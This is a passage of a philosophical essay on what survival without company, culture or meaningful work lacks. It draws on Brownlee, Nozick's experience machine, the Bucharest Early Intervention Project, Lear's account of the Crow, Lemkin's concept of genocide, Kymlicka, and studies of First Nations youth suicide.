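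The residents of the original facility, who live together, do quite well on part of Nussbaum's list. They are alive and healthy, and they can love, grieve and play. But they cannot go where they like or take part in political decisions, and they hardly have the social bases of self-respect when their keepers forbid them to teach their own language. The facility is unjust by Nussbaum's threshold, but this does not imply that the residents' lives are less than human. *Human Functioning and Social Justice* (1992) distinguishes two thresholds. A life below the lower one is so impoverished that it is not human at all, while a life between the two is human but not good. The residents' lives seem to fall between the two.

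Nussbaum's list cannot settle whether company is a part of well-being or a cause of it. A hedonist could accept the whole list as a practical guide to making people happy, and Nussbaum offers it for political purposes only, so that people who disagree about the ultimate meaning of life can still endorse it.

In *A Human Right against Social Deprivation*, Brownlee argues that adequate social contact is both a means to a decent human life and part of one. People need it to develop and keep their mental and physical abilities, but she holds that it is also valuable in itself, unlike money, which is worth having only for the food, shelter and education it secures. She defines social deprivation as a persistent lack of minimally supportive contact. The contact has to be decent, and she compares putting a prisoner in a cell with a deranged inmate to giving a starving person contaminated water.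 Yet she reports that many people who have endured solitary confinement say any companion, however horrific, is better than none.

That testimony is hard to reconcile with the idea that people want company only for the comfort it brings, although prisoners may simply find a frightening cellmate less painful than solitude. In *Being Sure of Each Other*, Brownlee (2020) makes the stronger claim that people need a secure tie to at least one other person to survive, let alone flourish.

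### The contented hermit

Some people choose to live alone and say that they are happy. Brownlee thinks the isolation of nuns, monks and explorers violates no right, just as a fast does not violate the right to food. But she also cites the political theorist Brian Barry's point that withdrawing from a hostile society is not much of a choice. This is a case of adaptive preference, in which people adjust what they want to a restricted set of options. Nussbaum reaches a similar position by making it the goal that people have capabilities and leaving each person to decide whether to use them. The American Amish think it wrong to vote but support the right to vote, and a hermit can likewise have the capability of affiliation without using it.

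This explains why nobody has wronged the hermit, but not whether her life is missing something. In her book, Brownlee treats social abilities as more fundamental than opportunities to meet people or actual connections with them, so she can say that a willing recluse still has the most important of the three. Stephanie Collins, in a review also titled *Being Sure of Each Other*, objects that social abilities are abilities to connect with people, so they would be worthless if connections were worthless. She also observes that the celebrated loners in Brownlee's book had friends or companions, as Henry David Thoreau did. Collins leaves open whether someone with no connections at all could flourish.

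Christopher Knight came closer to that than Thoreau. He walked into the woods of Maine in 1986, aged twenty, and stayed until the police arrested him in 2013. He said he spoke to one passing hiker in that time. He told the journalist Michael Finkel, who wrote about him in *The Stranger in the Woods* (2017), that he had not been lonely. Knight lived by breaking into holiday cabins, perhaps a thousand times, for food, batteries and books. So he depended on other people's work and read what they had written, even though he avoided their company. His account also relies on his own memory of those 27 years.

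If Knight was right about himself, Aristotle was wrong to think that nobody would choose to be alone. But friendship, which requires other people, can be part of some good lives without being part of all of them. An objective list theorist can say that Knight lacked friendship but had peace, reading and a close knowledge of the forest instead. A hybrid theorist can add that friendship would have done little for a man who did not want it. Both can still hold that, for people who do want friendship, it is part of a good life and not merely a means to one.

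Knight's case counts against the strong reading, since his life without company apparently had much of value in it. However, he could have left the woods at any time, whereas the residents of the single apartments did not choose to live alone and cannot leave.

### What the experience machine shows about company

Nozick's experience machine gives only limited evidence about whether people value company for its own sake. A person inside it would have all the experiences of friendship but no friend, so if people refuse to plug in, perhaps they want the friend. But the machine also takes away achievement and contact with reality, and people may refuse for those reasons instead. They may also distrust the technology or not want to leave the life they know.

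In *If You Like It, Does It Matter if It's Real?*, Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested the last possibility by reversing the choice. He asked 72 American undergraduates to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along, and asked whether they would want to leave. Each third of the students read a different description of their life outside the machine.

| Life outside the machine | Students who chose to leave |
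|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum security prison | 13% |
| No description | 54% |
| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |

Half of the students stayed rather than leave for Monaco, though most should have left if people cared above all about reality. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to abandon the life they have had so far, whether or not it is real, a tendency economists call status quo bias. Among students who knew nothing of the life outside, 54% stayed, but with only 24 students in each group, that is just one more student than in the Monaco group. Nearly half of those who knew nothing of the life outside still chose it, which suggests that reality mattered to some extent.

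Weijers also argued in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* that status quo bias best explains why people refuse the machine. He tried to remove its influence in stages, and summarised the results in a talk, *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018). Cutting distractions from Nozick's story changed the answers by 16 percentage points. Asking people to choose for a stranger changed them by another 12, and making the stranger someone who had already spent half his life in a machine changed them by 12 more, for a total of 40. Only the last stage isolates the effect of the status quo, though choosing for a stranger probably also weakens attachment to one's own present life.

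Basil Smith's *Can We Test the Experience Machine?* (2011) questioned whether this attachment is a bias. According to Weijers's *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Smith thought it rational to hold on to things of value, such as the people and places one knows. On this view, someone who turns down a fortune in Monaco to stay with her husband is not making a mistake about what matters. In De Brigard's story, however, she has just learned that her experiences come from a program, so her husband may not exist.

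Weijers then ran two surveys to find out how far relationships explain the answers. In the first, 140 Americans recruited online considered permanently entering a machine that would give them vastly more enjoyable experiences, including time with "enhanced versions" of their favourite people, but no contact with anyone real. He told them to ignore the effects on others and say what was best for themselves, and 42% chose the machine. In the second survey, 101 people read the same story, except that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and the participants would never have contact with them again, inside or outside. In this version, 68% chose the machine.

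Weijers concluded that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The surveys cannot show this, because the share of people who pick an option does not measure how much each of them values it. They do count against the idea that people value reality above everything else, since about two-thirds would rather have imitation friends than a real world without their own. A hedonist would expect the increase, because life outside would be less pleasant once everyone had gone. The first survey is harder for a hedonist to explain, because 58% turned down a far more enjoyable life when their friends were still outside, though a preference for the status quo may account for some of those refusals.

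In both surveys, respondents who said their relationships were supportive and rewarding were somewhat more likely to choose the machine, after Weijers controlled for some of their other answers. This may seem surprising, at least in the first survey, because people with good friends would have a reason to stay outside with them. Weijers warned that he had not yet corrected the analysis for the large number of variables he had tried.

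Weijers has also proposed a thought experiment in which the last human being can either stay in familiar surroundings or enter a machine that continues her old relationships. She would feel equal pleasure either way. He expects that most people would choose the machine, and takes this to show that home is mainly people, not places. If he is right, company is a more important supporting condition than surroundings, but he presented no data on what people would choose.

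A cleaner test would be a shared machine that a group of friends could enter together and in which they could really talk to one another. Anyone who refused Nozick's machine but accepted this one would show that she cared more about company than about physical reality. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, points out that users of virtual worlds such as Second Life find meaning and fulfilment there. Second Life is close to the shared machine because its users meet other people in it, so its appeal does not show that an imitation of company is good enough.

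Hedonists can again reply that people get more pleasure by caring about things for their own sake. They can also say that humans evolved to want real companions because those who lived alone tended to die, and that this desire persists in a thought experiment where a real companion is no longer of any use. This explanation may well be true, but natural selection also shaped the love of pleasure. A hedonist who dismisses the wish for real friends because it evolved must therefore explain why the love of pleasure should not be dismissed for the same reason.

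Philosophers disagree about how much weight surveys deserve here. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* discusses the expertise objection, which holds that trained philosophers judge such cases more reliably than the public does. Even a reliable survey could not decide whether friendship is part of a good life. But the surveys do undermine the old assumption that nearly everyone refuses the machine and does so for Nozick's reason. The better case for counting company as part of a good life comes from Taylor and from the example of the actor, who can produce every effect of a friendship when no friendship exists.

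### The Bucharest trial

A good deal of evidence suggests that people need company as a means to a good life, whether or not it is also part of one. Brownlee quotes the philosopher Matthew Liao's summary of studies of children in institutions. Those who received adequate care without love fell ill more often, lost interest in their surroundings, and sometimes stopped gaining weight or height. Most such studies compare children who ended up in institutions with children who did not, and the two groups may have differed from the start.

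The Bucharest Early Intervention Project avoided this problem by randomly assigning children to foster or institutional care. Romania still had tens of thousands of children in state institutions a decade after the fall of its communist government, and Bucharest had almost no foster care. In 2001 a team led by the American researchers Charles Nelson, Nathan Fox and Charles Zeanah selected 136 children, aged about six months to two and a half years, from six institutions. They assigned 68 to foster families, whom they had recruited and paid, and 68 to continued institutional care. They also followed 72 local children who had never lived in an institution.

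*Cognitive Recovery in Socially Deprived Young Children* (Nelson, Zeanah, Fox and colleagues, 2007) reported the project's results for intelligence. Smyke and colleagues (2010) later reported how many of the children had a secure attachment to a caregiver, meaning that they used that adult as a source of comfort and a base for exploring.

| | Foster care | Continued institutional care | Never in an institution |
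|---|---|---|---|
| Average IQ at 54 months | 81 | 73 | 109 |
| Secure attachment at 42 months | 49% | 18% | 65% |

The researchers chose at random which children went to foster families, so the eight-point gap between those children and the ones assigned to the institutions is good evidence that placement raised their intelligence. The much larger gap between both groups and the local children is harder to interpret, since it may partly reflect poverty, poor health before birth or the months before the trial began. Earlier placement also seemed to help. At 42 months, children who had joined a family before eighteen months scored 94 on average, compared with about 80 for those who had joined one after thirty months. This difference is weaker evidence because the researchers did not randomize the age of placement.

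Family care also affected the children's growth. Johnson and colleagues (2010) found that the average height and weight of the project's foster children rose to nearly normal within a year, although their head size did not. Children whose caregivers were more sensitive and affectionate caught up more.

The trial tested family care as a whole, so we cannot credit all of the improvement to company. Foster parents gave the children talk and affection, but also different meals, more toys and quieter nights. The children in the institutions had plenty of company from other children, but they lacked an adult who stayed with them and knew them. The researchers did not prevent these children from moving to families later, and many did. This probably made the measured differences smaller than those between a childhood in a family and one spent entirely in an institution.

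The distinction between a part and a means is less sharp for a child. A girl who never learns to trust anyone has lost a means to later friendships, and if friendship is part of a good life, she has lost much of that part too. Brownlee uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's idea of a "right-in-trust" to describe what society owes her. Adults must keep open the activities she can take up later only if someone cares for her now.

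### Isolation and mortality

Researchers can't randomly assign adults to years of isolation, so the evidence on how it affects them comes mostly from observing people who already have more or fewer social ties. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 such studies, which followed 308,849 people for an average of seven and a half years. People with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving to the end of a study (95% confidence interval 42% to 59%).

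Odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of dying, so this result does not mean that 50% more people survived. In a group of 50 people with strong ties and 50 with weak ones, it implies that when half of the hundred have died, about 27 or 28 of those with strong ties will still be alive, compared with 22 or 23 of those with weak ties, a difference of about five people.

The size of the effect depended greatly on how researchers measured relationships. Studies that combined several measures of involvement with other people found 91% higher odds of survival for those who were more involved. Studies that asked only whether a person lived alone found 19% higher odds for people who lived with others, and the margin of error included no effect. Living with others seems to protect people much less than taking part in their lives, which fits Aristotle's remark that people live together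 by sharing conversation and thought, not by feeding in the same place like cattle.

In *From Loneliness to Social Connection* (2025), the World Health Organization's Commission on Social Connection estimated that about one in six people worldwide is lonely. It distinguished loneliness, the painful feeling of having less connection than one wants, from social isolation, which is having too few social ties. The commission linked loneliness to about 871,000 deaths a year. Estimates of this kind apply the higher death rate observed among lonely people to the number of people who are lonely, so they depend on the assumption that loneliness caused the extra deaths. Around 24% of people in low-income countries reported loneliness, about twice the rate in rich countries. But poverty also shortens lives, which makes it harder to know how many of the deaths loneliness caused.

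The correlation could have several other explanations. Illness keeps people at home and strains friendships, so poor health may cause isolation before it causes death. Heavy drinking can both drive away friends and damage the liver. But Holt-Lunstad and her colleagues found a similar effect among people who differed in age, sex and initial health, so illness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Loneliness could also plausibly harm health through the body's response to threat. Brownlee cites the neuroscientist John Cacioppo, who found that loneliness sets off the same response as pain, hunger or fear, and whose studies associated long-term loneliness with raised blood pressure and weaker immunity.

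Attempts to help lonely patients live longer have been less encouraging. In the ENRICHD trial, which reported in 2003, American researchers randomly assigned 2,481 people who had recently had a heart attack, and who were depressed or had little social support, to usual care or to cognitive behavioural therapy. The therapy slightly improved patients' mood and sense of support, but after an average of 29 months about 24% of each group had died or had another heart attack. The course of therapy did not save lives, but the trial does not show whether friends would have, since a therapist is more like the actor in the single apartments than like a friend.

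Solitary confinement is the most extreme case among adults. Former prisoners told researchers that they became despondent, then slept for more than twelve hours a day and lost the energy to read, eat or move. Some began to hallucinate or injure themselves. Brownlee, who summarises these reports, grants that other features of prison may explain some of the damage.

### Can a keeper preserve the body alone?

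Step 3 of the objection is that biological preservation can succeed completely without the supporting conditions. This was already less simple for a population that has to raise children, and the evidence makes it doubtful when the missing condition is company.

The idea that physical care is enough without company is most doubtful for babies. In the 1940s the psychoanalyst René Spitz studied a foundling home that gave infants good food, clean rooms and medical attention but very little human contact. He reported that 34 of 91 children died within two years, while no child died in a prison nursery where mothers looked after their own babies. Later critics found his records poor, and a measles epidemic killed many of the children, so the figures do not reliably show the effect of neglect alone. Even so, Spitz's findings and the growth measurements from Bucharest make it risky to assume that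 an infant needs only food and medical care.

A keeper who cared only about healthy bodies and future births would therefore have to provide some company, and infants would need it from adults who stayed with them. If friendship and family affection are parts of a good life, the keeper would unintentionally preserve some of what is valuable. This makes the strong reading harder to apply to any population that lasts for generations.

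But isolation makes the body's survival only partly unstable. Most lonely adults live for many years, and a population can replace itself despite a higher death rate as long as someone brings up the children. The instability also depends on how human bodies happen to react to loneliness. A drug that blocked this reaction might let the residents of the single apartments live as long as anyone else, even though they would still have no one to talk to except the actor. Step 3 would then be true of them.

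## What is lost when a people survives but its way of life does not?

Unlike the residents of the single apartments, who have lost their friends and relatives, many Indigenous peoples of North America kept theirs in the nineteenth century but lost the way of life they shared. The best-known philosophical study of such a loss concerns the Crow, who hunted buffalo on the northern plains of what are now Montana and Wyoming.

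### "After this nothing happened"

In an 1851 treaty, the United States recognised more than thirty million acres as Crow country. A second treaty in 1868 left the Crow about eight million acres, and later cessions reduced this to little more than two million. By the mid-1880s hunters had almost exterminated the buffalo, the government had stopped the wars between tribes, and the Crow were living on a reservation, where they depended on rations and what they could grow. Disease kept killing many of them for decades, but they survived as a people.

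The Crow chief Plenty Coups told his life story to the writer Frank Linderman in the late 1920s. He talked at length about hunts and raids but hardly at all about the forty years since the buffalo disappeared. When they went, he said, his people's hearts fell to the ground and they could not lift them up again, and "After this nothing happened." Yet he had spent those years farming, keeping a store and travelling to Washington to defend the reservation.

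In *Radical Hope*, the American philosopher Jonathan Lear (2006) asked what Plenty Coups might have meant. Plenty Coups could have been describing depression, but Lear looked for a more literal meaning in the old Crow practice of counting coup. A warrior planted a stick in the ground in front of an enemy and had to hold that line or die. If he succeeded, he forced the enemy to recognise a Crow boundary, which mattered to a people who followed the herds and had no fixed borders. Men who had done this often received the highest honours, and Plenty Coups owed his name to the practice.

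Lear thinks the Crow suffered something worse than a ban on counting coup, which a man could still have defied and been punished for. Once intertribal war had ended, nothing a man did with a stick could count as counting coup. Lear compares two diners who want a buffalo burger. One learns that the last buffalo is dead, and the other lives in a future without restaurants, where nobody can "order" anything at all. A young man on the reservation was like the second diner, because he could not even try and fail to hold his line, as earlier warriors had.

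The facility's rules against festivals and language teaching are ordinary prohibitions. A grandmother there can sing a forbidden song under her breath, and she is still singing the same song. In this respect the Crow lost more than the residents. This also matters for the conditional reading, because opening the facility's doors would end the prohibitions at once, but lifting every restriction on the Crow would not have brought back their enemies or the buffalo.

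Charles Taylor, reviewing Lear's book for The New York Review of Books in 2007, explained why outsiders tend to underestimate such a loss. If classical concerts ended, a violinist would suffer badly, but she could still be a wife, earn a living or work for her church, because these parts of a modern life are largely independent. The parts of Crow life were much more tightly connected. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous man's exploits, women danced with scalps, and war was the main subject of prayer. Taylor asks what it means to be a father if you cannot hand on the skills of a warrior.

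Lear's account gives a defender of the moderate reading one way to argue that the remaining goods differ in kind from the lost ones. The Crow lost the standards by which they judged whether a life was going well, which is different from scoring lower on the same scale. But living by some of those standards harmed other people. The end of intertribal war saved Crow, Sioux and Cheyenne lives, and someone can welcome that while also thinking that young Crow men had nothing to replace war.

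### How much had the Crow lost?

Hubert Dreyfus, in *Comments on Jonathan Lear's Radical Hope*, objects that Lear wavers between claiming that the Crow way of life had become impossible and claiming that it had become unintelligible. The second claim is much stronger, and it is hard to reconcile with the interviews, in which Plenty Coups could explain what a coup was and Linderman could understand him. Lear could answer that describing a way of life is different from being able to use it to decide what to do. A historian may understand exactly what knighthood was without being able to become a knight. But then the practice still makes sense, and what has been lost is the chance to take part in it.

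Lear also relies heavily on four English words. Plenty Coups spoke to Linderman in Crow and in signs, partly through interpreters, and Linderman wrote the English. According to Linderman, Plenty Coups added that Linderman knew that part of his life as well as he did, having seen what happened to the Crow when the buffalo went. Plenty Coups may simply not have wanted to talk about bad years with someone who had witnessed them. Lear admits that he is describing what Plenty Coups could have meant, so this possibility does not refute his account of how a culture can collapse, but it weakens the case that the Crow experienced their own collapse that way.

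Another Crow elder, the medicine woman Pretty-shield, told Linderman that she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Her remark is probably the best first-hand support for Lear's reading. But she was also bringing up her grandchildren, worrying about how they would turn out, and telling Linderman jokes and stories. She still had people to love and things to do for them. Her testimony fits the moderate reading and counts against the strong one.

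### Radical hope

Like other Crow boys, Plenty Coups went into the mountains to seek a dream. He dreamed that buffalo came out of a hole in the ground, spread over the plains and vanished, and that strange spotted animals then came out of the same hole. A storm then knocked down every tree in a forest except one, the home of the Chickadee, a bird the Crow associated with listening to others and learning from their successes and failures. The elders took the dream to mean that white people would overrun the country and that the Crow might keep their land if they learned to listen like the Chickadee.

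Lear calls the attitude this made possible "radical hope". The Crow hoped that something good would follow the end of their way of life but, unlike someone hoping for rain, they did not yet have the concepts to say what it would be. Lear describes this, in a phrase quoted in Metapsychology's *Radical Hope*, as a hope for revival "in a form that is not yet intelligible". Radical hope also required a new idea of courage. A Crow warrior had shown courage by refusing to retreat from a line, but Plenty Coups had to show it by facing an unwelcome future without despairing or making a doomed last stand.

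The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government, and he had good grounds, since it had repeatedly broken treaties. Lear declines to say whether he or the Crow leader Plenty Coups was right. Taylor thinks Plenty Coups understood reality better, since he distrusted the government, cooperated warily and urged young Crow to go to university so that white people could not use their learning to oppress them. The comparison is not quite fair to Sitting Bull, because the Sioux were a common enemy of the Crow and the United States, so the Crow could offer the government an alliance that the Sioux could not.

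Radical hope complicates the conditional reading because Plenty Coups did not expect the old conditions to return. He hoped for new conditions in which his people would still recognise themselves as Crow. If such hope is reasonable, survival can have the kind of value the conditional reading describes even when the old life has gone for good. But hope for a good that nobody can describe is hard to test, since almost any outcome short of extinction could later be counted as fulfilling it.

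### The loss of land

Land was part of the way of life the Crow lost. Planting a coup stick meant claiming the ground behind it, so a people without ground to defend could not perform the act. Plenty Coups explained his alliance with the United States as the only course that might "save our beautiful country for us", and the Crow delegations to Washington did keep Congress from opening the whole reservation to settlers. But in 1920 Congress divided the remaining land among individual members of the tribe, and outsiders later bought or leased much of it.

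Land can be a supporting condition in several ways, and some of them have no substitute. Rations can replace the food it provides, though the government's did so poorly, but no other hill can replace the one where a particular person was buried or had a vision. The Sioux have made a similar claim about the Black Hills, which the United States took in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $105 million in compensation. The Sioux tribes have refused the money ever since, though many of their members are poor and the fund has grown to more than a billion dollars. Their refusal is partly strategic, because taking the money might end their claim to the hills, but people who valued the land only as a source of income would probably have accepted long ago.

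### Lemkin's idea of genocide

In *Axis Rule in Occupied Europe* (1944), the Polish lawyer Raphael Lemkin coined the word "genocide" for the destruction of a nation or ethnic group. He used it for both mass killing and a coordinated plan to destroy the foundations of a group's life, including its institutions, language, religion and economy, with the aim of annihilating the group. In his account, an oppressor first destroys the group's "national pattern" and then imposes its own.

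Lemkin drew his evidence largely from the decrees of the German occupation. In Luxembourg the occupiers made German the only language of instruction and required people with foreign first names to take German ones. They barred Polish youths from studying the liberal arts and sent them to trade schools, required painters and musicians to have licenses, and refused almost all requests by Poles in the annexed areas to marry. In Lublin, German soldiers set fire to the library of the Talmudic academy, which burned for twenty hours while the city's Jews stood by weeping. Lemkin described these measures, starvation rations, and mass murder as parts of a single policy, applied with different severity to different peoples.

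The occupiers wanted Luxembourgers to live on as Germans. That is fairly close to the case the objection describes, since the people would survive while their nationality disappeared. But Lemkin rejected "Germanization" as a general name for what was happening because it suggested that the Poles, "as human beings, are preserved" and merely acquired a new national pattern. He wanted a word that included the attack on their bodies. Leora Bilsky and Rachel Klagsbrun, in *The Return of Cultural Genocide?* (2018), argue that Lemkin put cultural genocide at the centre of his concept of genocide. Lemkin's text treats culture as essential to what a group is, but does not equate the loss of a culture with the murder of its members. The historian Dirk Moses adds that the concept was also broad for a political reason, since it let Lemkin cover Jewish and non-Jewish victims of the occupation with one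 term.

Lemkin also valued cultures for what they gave to others. In a passage quoted in Getty's *Cultural Genocide*, he wrote that each group's contribution to world culture "forms the wealth of all humanity". On this view, the burning of a library is a loss even to people who never read its books.

### Why the Convention left culture out

The first draft of the United Nations Genocide Convention, which Lemkin and two other experts helped to prepare in 1947, divided genocide into physical (killing), biological (preventing births) and cultural forms. A committee's 1948 draft kept an article against acts intended to destroy a group's language, religion or culture, and Pakistan's *Amendment to article III of the draft Convention* (1948) would have added forced conversion and the destruction of places of worship. But that autumn the General Assembly's legal committee voted 25 to 16, with 4 abstentions,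 to leave cultural genocide out of the Convention.

Some delegates thought mass killing and the destruction of culture too unequal to belong together. One of them, quoted by the Carnegie Council, said it defied logic and proportion to put "mass murders in gas chambers and the closing of libraries" in the same convention. Others feared for their own freedom of action. According to Schabas's *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention*, France warned in 1947 that including cultural genocide would invite political interference in states' domestic affairs, and wanted to leave the protection of minorities to human rights bodies. Canada, which was then running residential schools that separated Indigenous children from their families and languages, was also among the states opposed. But the Soviet bloc pressed for including culture until the last day. The Byelorussian delegate recalled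 that the Nazis had systematically destroyed cultural centres, according to the United Nations (1948) record.

The delegates did keep one act from the cultural list, the forcible transfer of children to another group, according to the drafting history in the United Nations' *Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide*. The children may grow up healthy and have children themselves, but the group they were taken from can disappear within a generation or two. Courts have still read the Convention narrowly. In the International Court of Justice's *Application of Genocide Convention* (2015), a case between Croatia and Serbia, the judges held that the intent must be to destroy a group physically or biologically. They reasoned that child transfer can meet this test because it can threaten a group's capacity to renew itself.

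The vote is weak evidence about the value of culture, because a state suppressing a minority's language had an obvious reason to keep the subject out of a criminal treaty. The argument from proportion does not depend on that motive, and most people would accept it when comparing the murder of a congregation with the closing of its library. It is less clear when comparing the killing of some members of a people with making it impossible for any of them to live as their parents did. Carstens (2026), in *Cultural Genocide's Surrogates*, argues that lawyers no longer need to reopen the definition, because other parts of international law now cover much of what the excluded article would have covered.

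### Social death

In *Genocide and Social Death*, the American philosopher Claudia Card (2003) argues that social death is central to genocide, even when the genocide includes mass murder. Social death is the loss of what she calls social vitality, which people have through relationships with their contemporaries and with earlier and later generations. These relationships give their lives identity and meaning. Other laws already forbid murder, torture and deportation, but Card thinks genocide is a distinct evil because each victim suffers this loss as a member of the group. She therefore finds the phrase "cultural genocide" misleading, because it implies that some genocides leave a group's culture unharmed.

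Card took the idea from the sociologist Orlando Patterson's *Slavery and Social Death* (1982). Patterson defined slavery as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons". A natally alienated person has no recognised claim on her parents or children and no recognised inheritance from her ancestors. Her owner can sell her son, and no court or neighbour will accept that she had any claim to him. Under hereditary slavery, people are born into this condition.

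The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust, unlike American slavery, did not natally alienate Jews, because the central traditions of Judaism survived it. Card replied that the survival of a tradition does not show that a given survivor is still connected to it. Someone who has lost her whole family and village may remember every prayer and have nobody to say them with. Card's reply is a good one and applies beyond this case, since a culture can flourish elsewhere and still do little for a person cut off from it.

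Card says it is far from obvious that physical death is worse than social death, though she admits that many people think it must be because it is more extreme. She adds that social death can make dying itself worse by taking away the rites and company that would have made it bearable. Critics can fairly answer that her account understates the harm of killing. A murdered woman loses her language, her relatives and her place among them, and also every other good she might have had, including the chance of finding new relatives and a new place. If Nagel is right that death is bad because of what it deprives us of, then death deprives a person of more than social death does.

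The choices of many Jewish parents during the Holocaust support the critics. They hid their children with Christian families, knowing that small children might forget their first religion and even their names. They plainly thought that growing up as a Christian in a stranger's family was better for a child than death. The parents also hoped to return, so their choice does not show how they would have judged a permanent separation. But few people would say that a mother with no such hope should have kept her child at home.

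Part of Card's case survives this criticism, because the feature that distinguishes a crime need not be the worst thing about it. A demand for money distinguishes kidnapping for ransom from other kidnappings, but the family's greatest fear is for the victim's life. Social death could likewise distinguish genocide from other mass murders without being worse than death. *Social death and the loss of a 'world'*, a study based on interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains of Sudan, found that the concept fit much of what they had suffered. All the interviewees were living in the United States or Britain, so some of the losses they described may have come from exile.

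Complete social death is also rarer than the phrase suggests. In *Social Death and Political Life in the Study of Slavery* (2009), the historian Vincent Brown argued that scholars had mistaken Patterson's abstract definition for a description of how enslaved people lived. Patterson himself had written that slaves had informal relationships, though their owners did not recognise these as binding. Brown describes how, after a woman died on the slave ship *Hudibras* in 1786, the other captive women protested until the crew let some of them watch her body being lowered into the water, to make sure the sailors treated it with respect. The women were still mourning a friend when they had almost no other supporting condition left.

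### One's own culture, or any culture?

Will Kymlicka, a Canadian political philosopher, argued in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989) and *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995) that people who lose their way of life need more than the chance to join another. He argues from individual freedom, which requires both options and an understanding of why they might be worth choosing. A girl who has never come across the idea of a court, for example, cannot hope to become a judge. People gain this understanding from the language and history of a "societal culture", Kymlicka's term for a culture that offers ways of living across school, work, worship, leisure and public life, usually in one territory and one language.

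Kymlicka argues that a culture is valuable to its members because choice depends on it, a role that people who simply mourn a culture often leave out. He distinguishes a culture's existence from its character at any one time. French Quebec, for example, became far less Catholic in the 1960s but remained a distinct society. By that standard, the Crow who became farmers kept their culture but changed its character, as long as they made the change themselves. Lear's claim that the old culture collapsed can fit the same facts, because he and Kymlicka mean different things by "culture".

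Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher from New Zealand, replied to Kymlicka's first book in *Minority Cultures and the Cosmopolitan Alternative* (1992). He described someone in San Francisco who eats Chinese food, listens to Verdi on Japanese equipment and practises Buddhist meditation. This person's choices have meaning, but their meanings come from many places. Waldron agreed that every option needs some cultural context, but argued that one culture need not supply the context for all of them. He added that cultures have always borrowed and changed, and that protecting one from change turns it into an exhibit.

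Kymlicka answered in *Multicultural Citizenship* that Waldron's cosmopolitan had never left his own societal culture. The cosmopolitan encounters Verdi and Buddhism in English, in a city whose schools, courts and employers all use a language he has spoken since childhood. Kymlicka accepted that people can move to a different societal culture, as migrants do, but thought they give up so much that nobody should have to do it unwillingly. He compared it to a vow of poverty, which nobody may impose on someone who has not chosen it. He also drew on Avishai Margalit and Joseph Raz's argument that people's identity rests more securely on belonging than on accomplishment, since belonging does not have to be earned.

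Kymlicka's argument works well for adults already raised in a culture, but Taylor pointed out in *The Politics of Recognition* (1992) that it is weaker for people not yet born. If a Crow child grew up speaking only English, in a family fully accepted by its neighbours, English-speaking America would be her context of choice, and she would have lost nothing that Kymlicka's argument gives a reason to protect. Few Crow children were accepted in this way. Government schools took away their language, and white society then refused to treat them as equals, so many had a secure place in neither culture. The facility also leaves children born inside it without a secure place in any culture, because it forbids their parents' culture and offers no other.

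### Suicide among First Nations youth

The psychologists Michael Chandler and Christopher Lalonde tried to measure what the loss of a culture does to young people. *Cultural Continuity as a Hedge against Suicide in Canada's First Nations* (1998) covered nearly two hundred First Nations communities in British Columbia from 1987 to 1992. Young people in these communities killed themselves at several times the rate of others in the province, but the rate varied widely between communities. Chandler had earlier found that most of the suicidal teenagers he interviewed in a psychiatric hospital could not explain why they would still be the same person in the future, while nearly all the other teenagers could. He and Lalonde suspected that all the young people in a community would find this harder to explain if the community had lost its past and had no control over its future.

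They scored each community on six markers: whether it had a measure of self-government, had long pursued a claim to its traditional lands, had a building for cultural activities, and ran its own schools, health services, and police and fire services. They later did a similar study of language with Darcy Hallett, covering 152 communities. In sixteen of them, a majority could hold a conversation in their Indigenous language.

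| Marker | Youth suicides per 100,000 a year, communities with it | Communities without it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-government | 18 | 121 |
| All six markers, compared with none | 0 | 138 |
| Majority speaks the language | 13 | 97 |

The rate generally fell as the number of markers rose, and Chandler and Lalonde found a similar pattern in data for 1993 to 2000. The zero is limited evidence because very few communities had all six markers and most were small. A community with a hundred young people and a suicide rate of 100 per 100,000 a year would average 0.6 suicides in six years and have about a 55% chance of none. The differences between large groups of communities are better evidence.

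These figures still do not show that culture was the cause. A community with less poverty and fewer family troubles may find it easier both to win self-government and to keep its young people alive. The figures also describe whole communities, so they cannot show whether the young people who died were the ones with the weakest ties to their culture. Only one of the six markers directly concerns cultural activities, and the psychiatrist Laurence Kirmayer and others have suggested that the study may have measured local control more than cultural continuity. The language study helps here because language is plainly part of a culture, and language predicted suicide rates even after the researchers accounted for the original six markers.

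Evidence from the rest of Canada is mixed. Mohan Kumar and Michael Tjepkema of Statistics Canada reported in 2019 that just over 60% of First Nations communities had no suicides between 2011 and 2016, so suicide rates are uneven outside British Columbia too. They also found that income, employment, education, marital status and place of residence together accounted for 78% of the extra risk among First Nations adults. That leaves less of the risk to attribute to culture, although much of the poverty dates from the loss of land. The Inuit evidence is harder to reconcile with Chandler and Lalonde's findings. Most Inuit in the northern territory of Nunavut speak their own language, and Inuit have been the majority under its government since 1999. Yet the same study found that the suicide rate among Inuit across Canada was about nine times that of non-Indigenous people.

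If Kirmayer is right about local control, letting residents hold festivals would not be enough to protect young people in the facility. They might be safer with a council of residents running the school and the clinic, even if the council chose to teach them in a new language.

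## What is lost when people are provided for but have no work that matters?

Suppose one of the facility's residents ran a bakery for thirty years before the government moved her community. Now the staff bring bread as good as hers every morning, and she has the whole day free. She has lost her work in three senses: as paid employment, as making something her neighbours needed, and as practising a skill that had taken her years to learn.

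Paid employment, effort that others need, and skill often occur separately. A father who gets up at night with a sick child does something the child needs without pay. A chess player may have great skill even though nobody would suffer if she stopped playing. Someone else may earn a good salary writing reports that no one reads. The facility has abolished all paid employment but only some of the effort that others need, since residents still comfort their friends and bring up their children. If the staff let the baker use an oven, she can keep her skill. The "useful work" in step 1 of the objection is effort that others need, so the loss of a wage does not by itself support that step.

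### The goods of work besides money

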